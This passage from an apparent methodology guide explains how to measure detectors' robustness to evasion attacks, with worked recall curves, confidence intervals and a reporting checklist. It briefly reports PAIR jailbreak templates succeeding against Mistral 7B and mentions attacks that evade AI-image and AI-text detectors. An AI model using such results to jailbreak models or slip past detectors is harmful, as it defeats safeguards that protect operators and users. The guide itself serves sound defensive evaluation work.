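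The area under the curve takes the whole curve into account, unlike a single crossing point. But it depends on where the range of attack strengths ends. It also depends on how well the model does without an attack, so Cinà and colleagues conclude that it doesn't fairly compare models whose performance differs at that starting point.

### One pair of detectors, several winners

An invented example shows how much the results of these measures can differ. Both detectors have a false positive rate of 1%, and the budget is the number of words changed.

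| Budget | 0 | 10 | 20 | 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recall of detector A | 0.99 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.36 |
| Recall of detector B | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.45 | 0.01 |

If straight lines join the points, detector A's area up to a budget of 20 is 10 × (0.99 + 0.60)/2 + 10 × (0.60 + 0.40)/2 = 12.95, or 0.65 after dividing by 20. The other areas below are calculated the same way, and the crossing points also come from these straight lines.

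| Measure | Detector A | Detector B | Better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normalised area up to 20 | 0.65 | 0.74 | B |
| Normalised area up to 40 | 0.51 | 0.48 | A |
| Area up to 40, divided by clean recall | 0.52 | 0.54 | B |
| Budget at 95% recall | 1.0 | Below 95% before any attack | A |
| Budget at 50% recall | 15 | 18.6 | B |
| Budget at 10% recall | Not reached by 40 | 35.9 | A |
| Half-fall breakpoint up to 40 | 8.1 | 19.9 | B |

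Extending the range from 20 to 40 changes which classifier has the larger area, and dividing by clean recall reverses the order again. All of these figures are correct. The curves cross at budgets of about 3 and 22, with B ahead between those points and A ahead outside them. If a message no longer sells anything after the spammer has changed 20 words, B is the better choice against a spammer who uses most of that budget. If messages still work after 40 changes, A is the better choice at that budget, because it catches 36% of them while B has reached the no-information line.

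As in the earlier sweep, the straight lines make the crossing points look more precise than they are. Detector A's recall could stay near 60% until 19 words, while B's could drop at 11, so the estimated crossings at 15 and 18.6 words don't establish that B crosses later than A.

The same problem affects the areas. If recall never rises as the budget grows, A's area up to 40 must lie between 0.43 and 0.60, and B's between 0.32 and 0.65. These ranges overlap too much for us to tell from the sweep which area is larger. Testing a few more budgets between 10 and 40 would narrow the ranges, but testing more messages at the same four budgets would not.

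### When clean recall is already low

In *Tricking Synthetic Image Detectors with Amortized Generative Attacks*, Awad, Elhady and colleagues (2026) attacked detectors of AI-generated images. They first measured clean recall for a public set of detectors on pictures from five image generators. Several detectors already missed most or a large part of the pictures, and the researchers kept only two. They argue that a further drop from a low starting point is a weak and possibly misleading sign that an attack works. They then added two newer detectors, for a total of four with clean recalls between 84% and 96%.

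A detector that catches only 8% of fake pictures before an attack can lose at most 8 percentage points of recall, so a small drop doesn't show that it resists attacks. Dividing the drop by clean recall doesn't solve this problem, because with 100 fake pictures the resulting attack success rate would depend on just the eight that the detector caught. Those eight are probably the most obvious fakes and may need larger changes than the pictures that a good detector catches, so the weak detector could appear unusually hard to evade.

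In the same study, one of the four detectors, GramNet, failed on compressed pictures even without an attack. It caught 93.5% of the original pictures but only 0.48% after the kind of JPEG compression that online platforms apply to uploads. When the researchers compressed pictures that they had already attacked, GramNet caught between 0.01% and 1.6% of them, depending on the attack. A reader who compared those figures with 93.5% would blame the attacks for a loss that compression causes by itself. For another detector, SPAI, compression alone lowered recall only from 84.3% to 83.8%, while one attack followed by compression lowered it to 0.8%, so almost all of that drop came from the attack. Awad and colleagues therefore advise comparing attacked pictures with unattacked ones that have been through the same processing.

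A platform that compresses or blurs uploads does the same to genuine photographs, so the FPR may also change. Blurring raised GramNet's recall to 98.7% and SPAI's to 92.7%. Blur may make AI-generated pictures easier to recognize, or it may make these detectors flag more pictures of every kind. Each detector's threshold stayed at 0.5, and recall at that fixed threshold isn't enough to tell which explanation is right. An operator whose platform processes every upload should set the threshold using processed photographs.

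### A proposed convention

Published studies use different levels, as the watermark and security-testing examples show. An evaluator who works under a certification scheme should check whether it prescribes one. For other evaluations, the following rules are a proposal, not an established standard:

- Before running the attacks, declare two levels: a recall of 50% for high evasion and 10% for near-total evasion. Add a higher level, such as 99%, if a single success would do serious harm.
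- Give each crossing point as the tested budgets on either side of it, for example "between 12 and 14 words".
- If recall never falls to a level, name the largest budget tested: "not reached by 60 words".
- If clean recall is already below a level, write "below 50% before any attack" and make no claim about evasion at that level.
- State the FPR, and report whether recall reached the no-information line.
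- Treat normalised area as a supplement, and give it with the budget range and the clean recall.

Other thresholds could work as well as 50% and 10%. 50% is convenient because anyone who has recorded the smallest evading change for every sample can find the crossing point by taking the median. The 10% level separates detectors like A, whose recall levels off at 36%, from those like B, whose recall collapses. Under these rules, A's entry would read "50% between 10 and 20 words, 10% not reached by 40", and B's would read "50% between 10 and 20 words, 10% between 20 and 40". These entries are less tidy than 15 and 18.6, but the measurements support them.

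### Attacks that searched for different lengths of time

A crossing point also depends on how long the attack searched at each budget. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Margin-Drop Coordinates for Cross-Budget Robustness Evaluation*, measured this effect for 42 image classifiers. They use "budget" to mean the amount of searching, and keep the permitted size of the change fixed. Extending the search from 10 steps to 200 cut the share of correctly classified pictures that survived the attack from 60.1% to 8.4% for one classifier, but by only 2 percentage points for another. The survival rate after 10 steps did not predict how much a classifier would later lose (rank correlation −0.006).

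Huang and colleagues looked for a better warning in data that a short attack already produces. For each picture they recorded four quantities:

- M, the lead of the correct answer's score over its closest rival before the attack
- L, the largest drop in that lead that a straight-line approximation predicts within the permitted size of change
- D₁, the actual drop after one step in the predicted direction
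- Dₖ, the largest drop found by the time the search has taken k steps

From these they computed three "margin-drop coordinates":

slack = M / L

shortfall = (L − D₁) / L

drift = (Dₖ − D₁) / L

Slack + shortfall − 1 − drift equals (M − Dₖ) / L, the lead that remains after the attack, in units of L. The attack on the picture fails if the result is positive.

For a spam filter, M would be the distance between a message's score and the threshold. Suppose this distance is 3.0, the predicted drop is 2.0, one attack step lowers the score by 1.6 and ten steps lower it by 2.4. The slack is 1.5, the shortfall 0.2 and the drift 0.4, which leaves 1.5 + 0.2 − 1 − 0.4 = 0.3. The filter still catches the message after ten steps, but a longer search would reach the threshold if it lowered the score by another 0.6.

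High drift means that the search kept finding improvements after its first step, so a longer search may well find more. Median drift after ten steps had a rank correlation of 0.81 with the later loss across the 42 classifiers, and 0.88 across a separate group. Seventeen of the 42 lost at least 20 percentage points under the long attack. If an evaluator could run the long attack on only 11 classifiers and chose those with the highest drift, all 11 would have been among these 17. Choosing by survival rate would have found five, about as many as choosing at random.

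Drift helps because two pictures can survive by the same margin for different reasons. One might have no shortfall and no drift, while another has a shortfall of 0.8 and a drift of 0.8, which cancel out. For one classifier, Huang and colleagues compared pictures with similar slack whose shortfall and drift nearly cancelled. The 200-step attack left 92% of the pictures surviving when both were low, compared with 33% when both were high.

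The coordinates could help evaluators decide which detectors need the longest attacks, but they can't replace those attacks or predict the budget at which recall will reach 50%. They require a score whose slope the evaluator can compute, and the evidence comes from image classifiers, so their value for malware or spam detectors is uncertain. The survival rates are also a reason not to compare a crossing point from a ten-step attack with one from a 200-step attack, even if both studies permitted changes of the same size.

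### A test of comparability

Crossing points from two studies are directly comparable if the studies have comparable data and the same FPR, scale of attack strength, attacker knowledge and definition of a working attack. When one of these differs, the studies may still support a one-sided conclusion. The arguments below hold exactly for the best possible attacks and become less reliable the further the studies' attacks fall short of them.

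A difference in FPR matters least when the detector with the higher recall also has the lower FPR. Suppose that, at the same attack budget, detector X has a recall of 60% at an FPR of 0.1%, and detector Y has a recall of 50% at an FPR of 1%. Lowering X's threshold until its FPR is 1% can only add alarms, so its recall would still be at least 60%, which is better than Y's. If the FPRs were swapped, X's higher recall might come entirely from its looser threshold. Anyone with the detectors' saved scores could check this by resetting the thresholds to give the same FPR.

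Scales of attack strength usually can't be converted into one another, but sometimes one limit includes everything another allows. Replacing ten characters affects at most ten words, so an attacker who may rewrite any ten words can do everything that one who may replace ten characters can. If detector X has a recall of 70% against the word-rewriting attacker and detector Y has 60% against the character-replacing one, X would have at least 70% against the character-replacing attacker too, and is the better detector there. Recall against the character-replacing attacker doesn't set a minimum for recall against the word-rewriting one, because rewriting ten words can change far more than ten characters.

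If the altered samples still exist, an evaluator can also measure them on a shared scale. Awad and colleagues compared Tricker, a neural network they trained to alter pictures, with MIG, which alters each picture separately and, unlike Tricker, limits the change to each pixel. When each attack had full access to its target, Tricker left lower recall than MIG, averaged over the four detectors (0.7% against 1.6%). It also changed the pictures less on average according to LPIPS, the learned measure of image difference (0.04 against 0.19). Tricker is therefore the stronger attack on average by both measures. For GramNet alone, though, MIG's changes were smaller (0.01 against 0.04), so Tricker isn't stronger by both measures against every detector.

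A similar one-sided argument works for attacker knowledge. If X keeps a recall of 60% against a white-box attacker and Y keeps 50% against an attacker who can't inspect it, X is the better detector against the weaker attacker too. If X faced the weaker attacker and Y the white-box one, the same figures wouldn't show which detector is better. In the synthetic-image study, average recall under Tricker was 0.7% for the detector it was trained against and 68% for the others. The first figure is near-total evasion and the second isn't high evasion at the 50% level, although the attack, the detectors and the image generators were the same.

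How much attackers know about the target can also change which attack is stronger. When attackers had full access to the target, recall fell to 0.4% under a third attack, MuMoDIG, and to 1.6% under MIG. When they had to work through a substitute, MIG was the stronger attack, with recall at 46% compared with 51% under MuMoDIG.

Studies may also disagree about what counts as a working attack. One might compute recall on all altered samples and another only on those that still do harm. If the first study reports the share w that still work and an overall recall of r, then

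(r − (1 − w)) / w ≤ recall on working attacks ≤ r / w

with any value below 0 or above 1 replaced by 0 or 1. The lower bound assumes that the detector flagged every broken sample, and the upper bound that it flagged none. In the earlier example of 200 altered spam messages, 160 still worked and the filter flagged 65 of the 200, so w is 80% and r is 32.5%. Recall on working messages must lie between 15.6% and 40.6% (the actual figure was 37.5%). A second filter with a recall of 50% on working messages is therefore better at this budget, provided the rest of the test is the same. A second filter with 30% could be better or worse. If a study doesn't report w, its recall says little about working attacks at budgets where many samples break.

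Differences in data are the hardest to correct for, because there is no general rule for which dataset is harder. MIG reduced average recall to 1.6% across 20 combinations of detector and image generator, but GramNet still caught 17.6% of the images from one generator. Two studies that each used a single generator could therefore have reported quite different results. Comparisons within each study remain valid, and if both studies find that X beats Y, the result is less likely to depend on one dataset. It also helps if both studies include the same reference detector. If its clean recall or crossing point differs a lot between them, the datasets are probably not equally difficult.

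If two conditions differ, the one-sided arguments still work when both favour the same detector. Suppose detector X has higher recall than detector Y, even though X was tested at a lower FPR and against a better-informed attacker. Both differences made X's test harder, so X is also better under Y's conditions. If X had the lower FPR but faced the weaker attacker, its higher recall doesn't show which detector is better, and someone has to test both under the same conditions.

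## Sample sizes, error bars and a complete worked report

Two evaluations can use the same kind of data, the same false positive rate (FPR) and the same attack but get different recall, because each tests a limited number of samples. The attack samples may happen to be slightly easier or harder to catch than attacks in general, which changes recall directly. The benign samples may happen to have unusually high or low scores, which moves the threshold and changes both the true FPR and recall at every attack budget.

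### How many attacks a recall figure needs

If a filter catches 85 of 100 attacks, its recall in the test is 85%, but its recall on all attacks of that kind could easily be 80% or 90%. Evaluators express this uncertainty with a 95% confidence interval, a range calculated by a method that captures the true value in about 95% of repeated tests.

The simplest formula adds and subtracts 1.96 standard errors, but it fails near 0% and 100%. If the filter caught all 100 attacks, the formula would give an interval of zero width, as if 100 samples had proved the filter perfect. The Wilson interval avoids this:

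(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

where p is the measured recall, n the number of attacks and z = 1.96. For 85 catches out of 100, it runs from 76.7% to 90.7%. The Clopper–Pearson interval uses exact binomial probabilities. Its lower limit is the recall at which a filter would catch 85 or more attacks only 2.5% of the time, and its upper limit is the recall at which it would catch 85 or fewer only 2.5% of the time. That gives 76.5% to 91.4%. It is usually a little wider because it guarantees at least 95% coverage. Either interval is acceptable if the evaluator names it.

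*Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026) uses such intervals to plan a test of a scanner that searches records of AI agents' work for violations. With 100 real violations, the scanner's estimated recall could be off by about 8.5 percentage points if it catches 85% of them, and by about 10 if it catches half. When violations are rare, finding 100 of them may be the hardest part of the test. Someone who can generate attacks can reach 100 more easily, but still needs many more for greater precision. At a recall of 50%, the Wilson interval extends 9.6 points either way with 100 attacks, 4.4 with 500 and 2.2 with 2,000.

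A detector that misses nothing in the test needs a different calculation. If its true miss rate is q, the chance of no misses in n independent attacks is (1 − q)^n. This is 5% when q is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. By this "rule of three", a detector that catches all 500 attacks may still have a true miss rate of up to about 0.6%. An operator who needs 99% recall must test about 300 attacks without a miss, or about 475 with one miss.

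The same rule applies to false alarms. *MEMSAD* (2026), which tests a detector of text planted in an AI agent's memory, found no false alarms among 1,000 benign samples and gives a Clopper–Pearson interval of 0 to 0.4% for the FPR. (The upper bound is 3.7/n instead of 3/n because a two-sided interval leaves only 2.5% on each side.) This result therefore doesn't show that the detector would meet an FPR limit of 0.1%.

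### How many benign samples a threshold needs

An FPR of 0.1% allows one false alarm in 1,000 benign samples. An evaluator with only 1,000 benign samples has to set the threshold at or just below the highest benign score, so one unusual sample can change the threshold a lot.

Yao and Juarez (2026), in *FARE*, give the exact size of this error. Their detector checks whether an image came from a particular AI image generator, but the result applies to any detector with continuous scores and independent benign samples. If the threshold is the r-th highest of m benign scores, the true FPR follows a beta distribution:

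true FPR ~ Beta(r, m + 1 − r)

They used the tenth-highest score among 10,000 benign images as the threshold for a target false positive rate of 0.1%. This is slightly stricter than the rule given earlier, which would use the eleventh-highest. The table also shows this calculation for smaller and larger samples.

| Benign samples | Threshold | Central 95% range of the true FPR | Chance that it exceeds 0.1% |
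|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | Highest score | 0.003% to 0.37% | 37% |
| 10,000 | Tenth-highest | 0.048% to 0.171% | 46% |
| 100,000 | 100th-highest | 0.081% to 0.121% | 49% |

With 1,000 benign samples, the true FPR could easily be three times the budget or a tenth of it. A larger sample narrows this range, but the chance of exceeding the budget stays close to half because the method leaves no margin below the budget. Tong, Feng and Li (2016), in *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)*, showed this with 1,000 simulated datasets. They set each threshold so that the sample FPR was at most 5%, and only about half of the resulting classifiers had a true FPR below 5%.

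An operator who can't tolerate this risk needs a stricter threshold. Tong and colleagues choose the lowest threshold for which the chance of exceeding the budget is at most δ. For a budget of 0.1% and a δ of 5%, that threshold leaves four of 10,000 benign samples above it, or 83 of 100,000. The larger sample therefore costs the detector less recall. With too few samples, even the highest benign score isn't strict enough. *Neyman-Pearson classification* (2018) gives the minimum number as

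n ≥ log δ / log(1 − α)

where α is the budget. For 0.1% and 5%, this comes to 2,995 benign samples, the same 3/α that the rule of three gives.

*How Short Is Too Short?* (Janga and Zhan, 2026) measured how both kinds of error affect the FPR of three detectors of AI-written text, at six passage lengths and with a target FPR of 5%. The study randomly split the documents into a set for choosing the threshold and a set for testing, and repeated this 300 times. The average FPR was between 4.9% and 5.0% for every detector and length, but individual splits varied much more. For Binoculars on 200-token passages (tokens are words or pieces of words), the central 95% of results ranged from 3.2% to 6.8%.

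In the one division that Janga and Zhan report in detail, that FPR was 6.83%, with a Clopper–Pearson interval of 5.4% to 8.5%. The interval can exclude the 5% target even though the method meets that target on average, because it is calculated for a fixed threshold and covers only the error from the test samples. Janga and Zhan call the result an ordinary draw. It lies just outside the central 95% of the repeated divisions, but one such result among 18 is not surprising.

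### Comparing results on the same attacks

Evaluators should use the same attacks for every detector and every attack budget, so that no detector gets an easier set.

Suppose that detector A catches 340 of 500 attacks and detector B catches 315 of the same 500, a difference of five percentage points. If each had faced its own 500 attacks, the 95% interval for the difference would run from −0.9 to 10.9 points, and B might be the better detector. But the evaluator also knows that 40 attacks got past B alone and 15 got past A alone, while the detectors agreed on the other 445. The standard error of the difference is then

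√(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n

where b is the number that only A caught and c the number that only B caught. With b = 40, c = 15 and n = 500, this gives an interval of 2.1 to 7.9 points, so A is probably better. The separate recall figures aren't enough for this calculation, which is a good reason to publish the decision on every sample.

The formula also applies to one detector at two budgets. The points on a recall curve then come from the same set of attacks, and an unusually easy set raises the whole curve, so five high points aren't five independent pieces of evidence.

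### Samples that come from the same source

All the intervals so far assume independent samples. Evaluators often break this assumption by making several attacks from one original. If each of 100 source texts supplies five attacks, a detector that catches one version of a text will probably catch the others. The effective number of attacks is roughly

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

where m is the number of versions per source and ρ is the correlation between the results for two versions of one source. With n = 500, m = 5 and ρ = 0.5, the 500 attacks provide about as much information as 167 independent ones, and the error bars should be about 70% wider.

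Li and colleagues handled this by resampling whole sources. Their sample from the RAID benchmark has 12,871 sources with 13 documents each: a human text, an AI-written counterpart and eleven attacked versions. They kept each source's documents together when they split the data for tuning, threshold setting and testing, and when they calculated intervals. To calculate an interval, they randomly drew as many sources as the test set contained, with replacement, and recalculated recall from all the relevant documents of those sources. They repeated this 2,000 times and took the middle 95% of the results as the interval. When they compared two versions of a detector, they used the same draws for both, so the comparison was also paired.

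They left the thresholds unchanged in every draw, so these intervals don't include the error from the benign samples used to set the thresholds. *Beyond Fixed-Context Likelihood* (2026) resamples human and AI texts separately and recomputes the threshold for a 5% FPR each time, which covers both errors. This method works at a 5% FPR with thousands of human texts, but it works badly at 0.1% with 1,000. No resampled set can contain a benign score higher than the highest in the original data, so the beta distribution is safer in that case.

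Related samples do more damage when some are in the training data and others are in the test data. Islam and Shihavuddin found this in the power-grid dataset, which consists of 15 files whose neighbouring rows are often nearly identical. When they assigned individual rows to training and testing at random, 45.8% of the test rows had a near-copy in the training data. When they kept whole files out of training, the share fell to 5.0%. The table shows how the choice of split affected LightGBM, their most accurate detector.

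| How they divided the data | Test rows with a near-copy in training | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Random rows | 45.8% | 0.905 |
| Whole files held out | 5.0% | 0.594 |

Random guessing scores about 0.50, so most of the detector's apparent skill disappeared. Retuning it for the new division recovered only 0.009. Most of the loss came from normal rows, which the detector now mostly labelled as attacks, so the random division did not reveal that the false positive rate was too high to be usable. LightGBM also looked much better on random rows than three newer kinds of model, which scored between 0.63 and 0.77, but all four scored about the same when whole files were held out.

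The researchers conclude that a claim about new files rests on 15 independent units, although the dataset has 78,368 rows. Error bars computed from rows would be far too small. On two simulated power grids, whose data contained no near-copies, holding out whole days lowered macro-F1 by only 0.009 and 0.026. Evaluators should therefore check their own data for near-copies before deciding how much to trust a random split. Most of the attack tests on these detectors, described earlier, also used a random split, but the quantum kernel also collapsed under direct attack when whole files were held out.

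### Separate results for each kind of attack

A detector's average recall over several kinds of attack depends on how many samples of each kind the evaluator included. If a detector catches 95% of one kind and 15% of another, its average recall is 55% with equal numbers of each and 87% with nine times as many of the first kind. The evaluator should therefore report recall for each kind of attack as well as the combined result.

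To report how often at least one kind of attack succeeds, an evaluator has to record which samples each kind succeeded on, because the separate success rates don't determine the combined rate. Maple and colleagues ran a jailbreak method called PAIR with three different templates on 100 harmful requests to the language model Mistral 7B. The templates succeeded on 53%, 55% and 69% of the requests, and at least one succeeded on 88%. From the three separate rates, a reader could only have worked out that the combined rate was between 69% and 100%. Reporting each kind separately also requires more samples, since 500 attacks divided among five kinds leave 100 for each, with error bars of up to ten points.

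Benign samples need the same treatment, because the false positive rate (FPR) can vary with their source and length. Janga and Zhan used one threshold for all their human texts. For 50-token passages, the FPR was 13.2% on Wikipedia and 0.8% on news, although the overall rate was close to the 5% target. A Binoculars threshold set on 200-token passages flagged 29.4% of ten-token human passages.

A claim about a training method needs results from several trained detectors. *Unchecked or Falsely Accused?* (2026) trained detectors of AI-written Kazakh text from three random starting points, with everything else the same, and set thresholds for an FPR of 1%. With one version of the training data, recall ranged from 32.4% to 99.7% across the three starting points. The highest-scoring human texts and many AI texts scored just below 1, so the threshold could fall in the middle of the AI texts' scores.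 An interval based on one trained detector can't include this variation, which matters to anyone who plans to retrain but not to an operator who will use that exact detector.

### A complete worked report

A magazine publisher receives about 5,000 articles a day and wants to find the ones written by AI. Its editors can deal with about five false alarms a day, so the false-alarm budget is 0.1%. The publisher worries that people will edit AI-written articles until they pass. All the numbers in this example are invented.

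The report begins with the conditions of the test:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Detector | Version 2.1, with no changes after the threshold was fixed |
| Benign samples | 100,000 recent articles by people, none of them in the training data |
| Threshold | The 101st-highest benign score, which leaves 100 articles above it (FPR 0.1%) |
| Attack samples | 500 AI-written articles, each from a different prompt, with no near-copies in the training data |
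| Attack budget | Up to 0, 5, 10, 20 or 40% of tokens edited |
| Attacker | Sees the detector's score and may submit up to 1,000 versions of each article |
| Attacks | Three editing methods; an article evades if any method succeeds at that budget or a smaller one |
| Working attack | An editor would still accept the article; an edit that fails this test doesn't count |

An article whose larger edits all fail the last test keeps its best acceptable version from a smaller budget. All 500 articles therefore still work at every budget. At a budget of 10%, the detector catches 340, so recall is 340/500 = 68%. With z²/n = 3.84/500 = 0.0077, the Wilson interval is

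(0.68 + 0.0038 ± 1.96 × √(0.000435 + 0.000004)) / 1.0077

which runs from 63.8% to 71.9%. The other rows follow in the same way.

| Tokens edited, up to | Caught | Recall | 95% interval | Evasion rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 480 | 96% | 93.9% to 97.4% | 4% |
| 5% | 430 | 86% | 82.7% to 88.8% | 14% |
| 10% | 340 | 68% | 63.8% to 71.9% | 32% |
| 20% | 190 | 38% | 33.9% to 42.3% | 62% |
| 40% | 60 | 12% | 9.4% to 15.1% | 88% |

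Recall passes 50% between budgets of 10% and 20%. A straight line between those points puts the crossing at

10% + (68 − 50)/(68 − 38) × 10% = 16%

The interval at 10% lies entirely above 50% and the interval at 20% lies entirely below it, so the true curve probably crosses 50% between those two points. If every article that evades at 10% also evades at 20%, the sampling error in the interpolated figure is only about one percentage point either way. But the true curve may not be straight, so the report gives the crossing as "between 10% and 20% of tokens, about 16% by interpolation".

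Measured recall stays above 10% at every budget, but its interval at the largest budget starts at 9.4%, so the evaluator can't rule out that true recall there is already below 10%. Recall is still far above the no-information line of 0.1%.

The intervals in the table cover only the uncertainty from sampling 500 attacks. The threshold is also uncertain because it was set on a sample of 100,000 benign articles, and its true FPR is probably between 0.08% and 0.12%. The evaluator therefore also tries the thresholds that flag 80 and 120 of those articles. At a budget of 10%, recall is 66% when 80 are flagged and 70% when 120 are, so the threshold adds less uncertainty than the attack samples do.

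The report adds three results that the main table would hide:

- At a budget of 20%, recall is 71% against spelling changes, 52% against word replacement and 47% against sentence rewriting. It falls to 38% when the attacker can choose among them. Random edits of the same size leave it at 89%.
- Authors writing in a second language wrote 10,000 of the benign articles and received 40 of the 100 false alarms. Their FPR is 0.4%, four times the overall rate.
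- If 1% of submissions are AI-written, the detector catches 48 a day without edits and raises about five false alarms, so 91% of its alarms are correct. If everyone edits up to 20% of tokens, it catches 19 a day, and 79% of its alarms are correct.

The figure plots recall, from 0 to 100%, against the share of tokens edited, from 0 to 40%, on linear axes. Five dots joined by thin dashed lines show the measured values, and vertical bars show their intervals. Horizontal lines mark 50% and 10% recall, and light shading covers the range from 10% to 20% of tokens edited, where recall crosses 50%. A second, paler curve shows recall under random edits. The caption gives the FPR, the numbers of benign and attack samples, and the attacker's access to the detector.

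The publisher's managers may read only one sentence, so the report puts it at the top:

> When set to flag about one human-written article in 1,000, the detector catches 96% of unedited AI-written articles but only 38% when someone skilfully edits up to a fifth of the text. The magazine therefore shouldn't rely on it alone.

### A checklist for judging a published curve

Some signs in the second column can have innocent explanations, but each is a reason to look for the missing information before using the result.

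| What a sound evaluation does | Sign that the evaluator neglected it |
|---|---|
| Declares the FPR before the attack and relates it to the operator's workload | The paper gives only AUC, accuracy or F1, or an odd FPR that happens to favour one detector |
| Keeps one threshold for all attacks and budgets | Recall stays high under attack, but nobody reports the false alarms |
| Uses enough benign samples for the chosen FPR | The paper claims an FPR of 0.1% from 1,000 benign samples |
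| Uses benign samples like those the operator will see | All of them come from one tidy public collection, with no FPR for separate groups |
| Keeps related samples out of both training and test data | The authors divided a few long recordings by random rows, and clean recall is nearly perfect |
| Starts at zero and tests several budgets | The paper reports one attack strength, or only the drop in recall |
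| Counts only attacks that still work | The largest budget would ruin the sample, but the paper doesn't say how many survived |
| Attacks each detector directly | Every detector faced the same altered samples, made for another model |
| Checks that the attack is strong | Recall rises with the budget, or stays high with no limit on changes |
| States how many attempts and queries the attacker had | The paper gives a success rate without the number of tries |
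| Gives sample sizes and intervals | Recall has a decimal place, but the number of attacks is missing |
| Reports a crossing as the tested budgets on either side | A crossing at "16.2%" comes from tests at 10% and 20% |
| Shows each kind of attack and the combined result | The only figure is an average over all attacks |
| Repeats the training when the claim is about a method | The paper ranks methods by one trained detector each |
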